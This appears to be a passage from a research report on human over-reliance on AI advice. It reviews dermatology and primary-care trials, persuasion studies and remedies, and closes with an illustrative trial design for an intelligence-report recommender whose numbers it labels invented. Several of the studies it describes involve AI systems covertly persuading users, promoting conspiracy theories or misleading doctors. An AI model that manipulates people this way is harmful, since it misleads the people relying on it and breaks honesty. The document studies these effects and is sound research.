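Most of the experiments on professionals have involved doctors, who, like analysts, must reach a judgment from incomplete evidence. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. After giving an answer, the physicians saw the model's answer and the passages it cited from guidelines and textbooks. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own. The model wrote no reasons, so the passages were the only explanation.

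The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Chanda and colleagues found that when a physician was wrong and the model right, the physician switched to the model's answer in 110 of 171 cases (64 percent). When the physician was right and the model wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases (65 percent).

| Physician's view of the passages | Adopted right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
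|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A passage about the right disease can seem to support an answer without showing that the answer is correct. Physicians who thought they had found support usually gave up their own correct answer. The numbers are small, though, and the researchers did not control which passages looked supportive. Physicians who were already unsure may have judged the passages more generously, so the passages may not have caused all of the difference.

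In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an assistant that gave brief written reasons. Thirteen family physicians conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with the assistant listening and displaying possible diagnoses. The physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it. The paper lists the company that makes the assistant among its authors' affiliations.

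The assistant also ran in the background when physicians could not see it. When its suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it made the same mistake 55.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for those who did not. Counting every shared mistake as over-reliance would therefore have greatly exaggerated the problem. The 17-point difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.09).

Training may not be enough to protect people from wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues cite a trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in which wrong advice lowered the accuracy of doctors who had been taught about AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) offers some contrary evidence from real clinics. It reports that specialists' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had assessed the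 patient first, with no sign that doctors were copying it. But the comparison did not look separately at the cases where the chatbot was wrong, which would reveal over-reliance.

### Evidence from persuasion experiments

Most of the models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones argue much better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), thousands of people discussed British policy questions by text with an AI or a human who was trying to change their minds. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions.

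The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. People were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

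In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. People reported more trust in AI after it argued for the conspiracy than after it argued against it. Telling the model to be accurate sharply reduced the harm.

These results are only indirect evidence about decision aids. The British experiments measured changes of opinion on policy questions, which are not errors, so they cannot show whether people became worse at rejecting bad arguments. The researchers also told the models to argue for one side, while an analyst's system should recommend whatever the evidence supports. Participants in online surveys have little reason to resist a good argument, whereas an analyst is accountable for the decision.

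Chatbots are also much less persuasive when persuasion is not the subject of the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

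An analyst's situation is closer to the open conversation, because the model's reasons concern the question the analyst has to decide. In the British experiments, the AI's persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that doesn't help much here, because an analyst may act on a recommendation within a minute of reading it.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to have the model state how sure it is. Steyvers and colleagues collected people's reactions to explanations that began "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", then kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's own probability. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation made by selecting responses, and nobody has yet shown the same benefit with people who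 used such a system throughout. The benefit also depends on the quality of the model's probabilities, because a model that gives a wrong answer a high probability would still write "I am sure".

In the fact-checking experiment, showing people arguments for both sides raised their accuracy from 35 to 56 percent when ChatGPT was wrong but lowered it from 87 to 73 percent when ChatGPT was right. If people behaved the same way with other models, showing both sides would improve average accuracy only with a model that is right less than 60 percent of the time. ChatGPT was right 78 percent of the time, so showing both sides would be worthwhile only if people's errors when it is wrong did at least 2.4 times as much harm as their errors when it is right.

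Some people who saw arguments for both sides were helped when the model failed to argue for one of them. In about a quarter of the judgments they explained, they said that both arguments supported the same answer. A model that can out-argue champion debaters may rarely make this mistake.

Contradictions within an explanation are also a clue that the answer is wrong. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People answered correctly 30.3 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7 percent when it did not. There were only three such questions, so some of the difference may be due to the questions themselves. But in the fact-checking experiment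 too, the most common reason people gave for correctly rejecting ChatGPT's judgment was that it had contradicted itself.

Developers cannot count on a model's mistakes being this visible. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues recommend that software look for contradictions and highlight them. Users might then reject right answers that also come with contradictory reasons, and the harm would depend on how often such answers occur. The researchers could not measure this because none of the right answers in their experiment came with contradictory reasons.

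Showing people evidence instead of arguments has worked best so far, but they have to read it. In the fact-checking experiment, the Wikipedia passages caused much less over-reliance than ChatGPT's reasons but took people two and a half times as long. Showing both saved no time compared with the passages alone and seemed to bring back some of the over-reliance. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that links also helped people reject wrong answers, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Those links led to real and mostly accurate pages. The dermatology trial shows how evidence can mislead people when it only appears to support the answer.

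Asking users for their own judgment first does not solve the problem either. The dermatologists all gave an answer before they saw the model's, and still switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about a third of the cases where this was possible. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a trial by Everett and colleagues that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Doctors did better with either than with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. Forming a judgment first also takes time, which partly defeats the purpose of a system meant to reduce an analyst's workload.

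Evidence on whether warnings reduce persuasion is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on British policy questions. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, a similar warning made no detectable difference. That may be a good result, since the AI was arguing for the truth. A warning on every recommendation could make an analyst doubt the correct ones too.

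### A trial for a model that recommends reports

A military buyer cannot learn from these experiments how analysts will respond to a particular system. The following trial design is an illustration with invented numbers. A language model reads incoming intelligence reports, recommends whether an analyst should pursue each one or set it aside, and gives its reasons in a paragraph. The tester collects 100 old reports whose value is now known. The model's recommendations are right for 80 of them and wrong for 20. The tester uses the model's own mistakes because planted ones might be easier or harder to notice.

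The tester divides 120 analysts at random into six groups of 20. Everyone judges the same 100 reports without learning the results. Four of the groups follow the DARPA program's template:

- The first group sees the recommendation and the model's full reasons.
- The second sees a partial explanation, consisting only of the passages from the report that the reasons quote.
- The third sees the recommendation alone.
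- The fourth uses the best existing tool, which ranks reports by keywords and gives no reasons.

The fifth group sees the same recommendations with reasons written by a second model. This model can read the report but receives only the recommendation from the first model, so its reasons contain no information about how the first model decided. The sixth group works without AI, and the tester compares its choices with the first model's recommendations, as Cusacovich and colleagues did.

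| Group | Wrong recommendations accepted | Right recommendations rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own reasons | 14 of 20 | 6 of 80 | 80 |
| Quoted passages | 9 of 20 | 12 of 80 | 79 |
| Recommendation alone | 11 of 20 | 14 of 80 | 75 |
| Existing tool | 15 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 71 |
| Second model's reasons | 14 of 20 | 7 of 80 | 79 |
| No AI | 8 of 20 (by coincidence) | 24 of 80 (by coincidence) | 68 |

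Each figure is an average per analyst. With the model's own reasons, analysts accepted 14 of 20 wrong recommendations (70 percent over-reliance) and rejected 6 of 80 correct ones (7.5 percent under-reliance). With the recommendation alone, they accepted 11 of the wrong ones (55 percent) and rejected 14 of the correct ones (17.5 percent). Adding the reasons prevented 8 errors of under-reliance and caused 3 of over-reliance, which raised the number of correct decisions from 75 to 80. Analysts would also have made 80 correct decisions by accepting every recommendation unread.

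Analysts in the group without AI made the same mistake as the model on 8 of the 20 reports, so the model could have caused the mistake on only the other 12. The recommendation alone led analysts to make it on a net 3 of those 12, and the recommendation with reasons did so on a net 6, twice as many.

In this example, the second model's reasons had almost the same effect as the first model's own, so analysts were responding to a good argument for the recommendation and learned little or nothing from the first model's account of itself. If they had accepted fewer wrong recommendations with the first model's reasons, the tester would have some evidence that those reasons reveal when the model is likely to fail. If they had accepted fewer with the second model's reasons, that model's weak arguments for wrong recommendations could serve as a check on the first model.

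The quoted passages led to one fewer correct decision than the full reasons, but a buyer might still prefer them. They prevented 5 errors of over-reliance and added 6 of under-reliance, so they are the better choice if an error of over-reliance does more than 1.2 times as much harm as one of under-reliance. The tester should also count the two kinds of wrong recommendation separately. If 8 of the model's 20 mistakes were recommendations to set aside important reports, and analysts set aside 7 of those reports after reading the full reasons but only 3 after reading the passages, the 4 additional missed reports could matter more than everything else in the table.

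Twenty analysts per group would be enough to detect some of these differences. If the number of wrong recommendations each analyst accepts has a standard deviation of 3, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 1.9. The increase from 11 to 14 is larger than that. But the real difference between the effects of the two models' reasons could be almost 2 in either direction, despite the equal scores. To reduce the margin to 1, the tester would need about 70 analysts per group, or 420 in all. Hood recruited fewer than a fifth as many imagery analysts for the satellite image experiment.

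A tester with fewer analysts could drop the existing tool and the quoted passages, or have each analyst judge different reports under different conditions, as Kim, Vaughan and colleagues did with their eight questions. The second option would need fewer analysts because each would serve as their own comparison. But an analyst who notices the model make an obvious mistake under one condition may become more suspicious under the next, so the tester would have to vary the order of the conditions.
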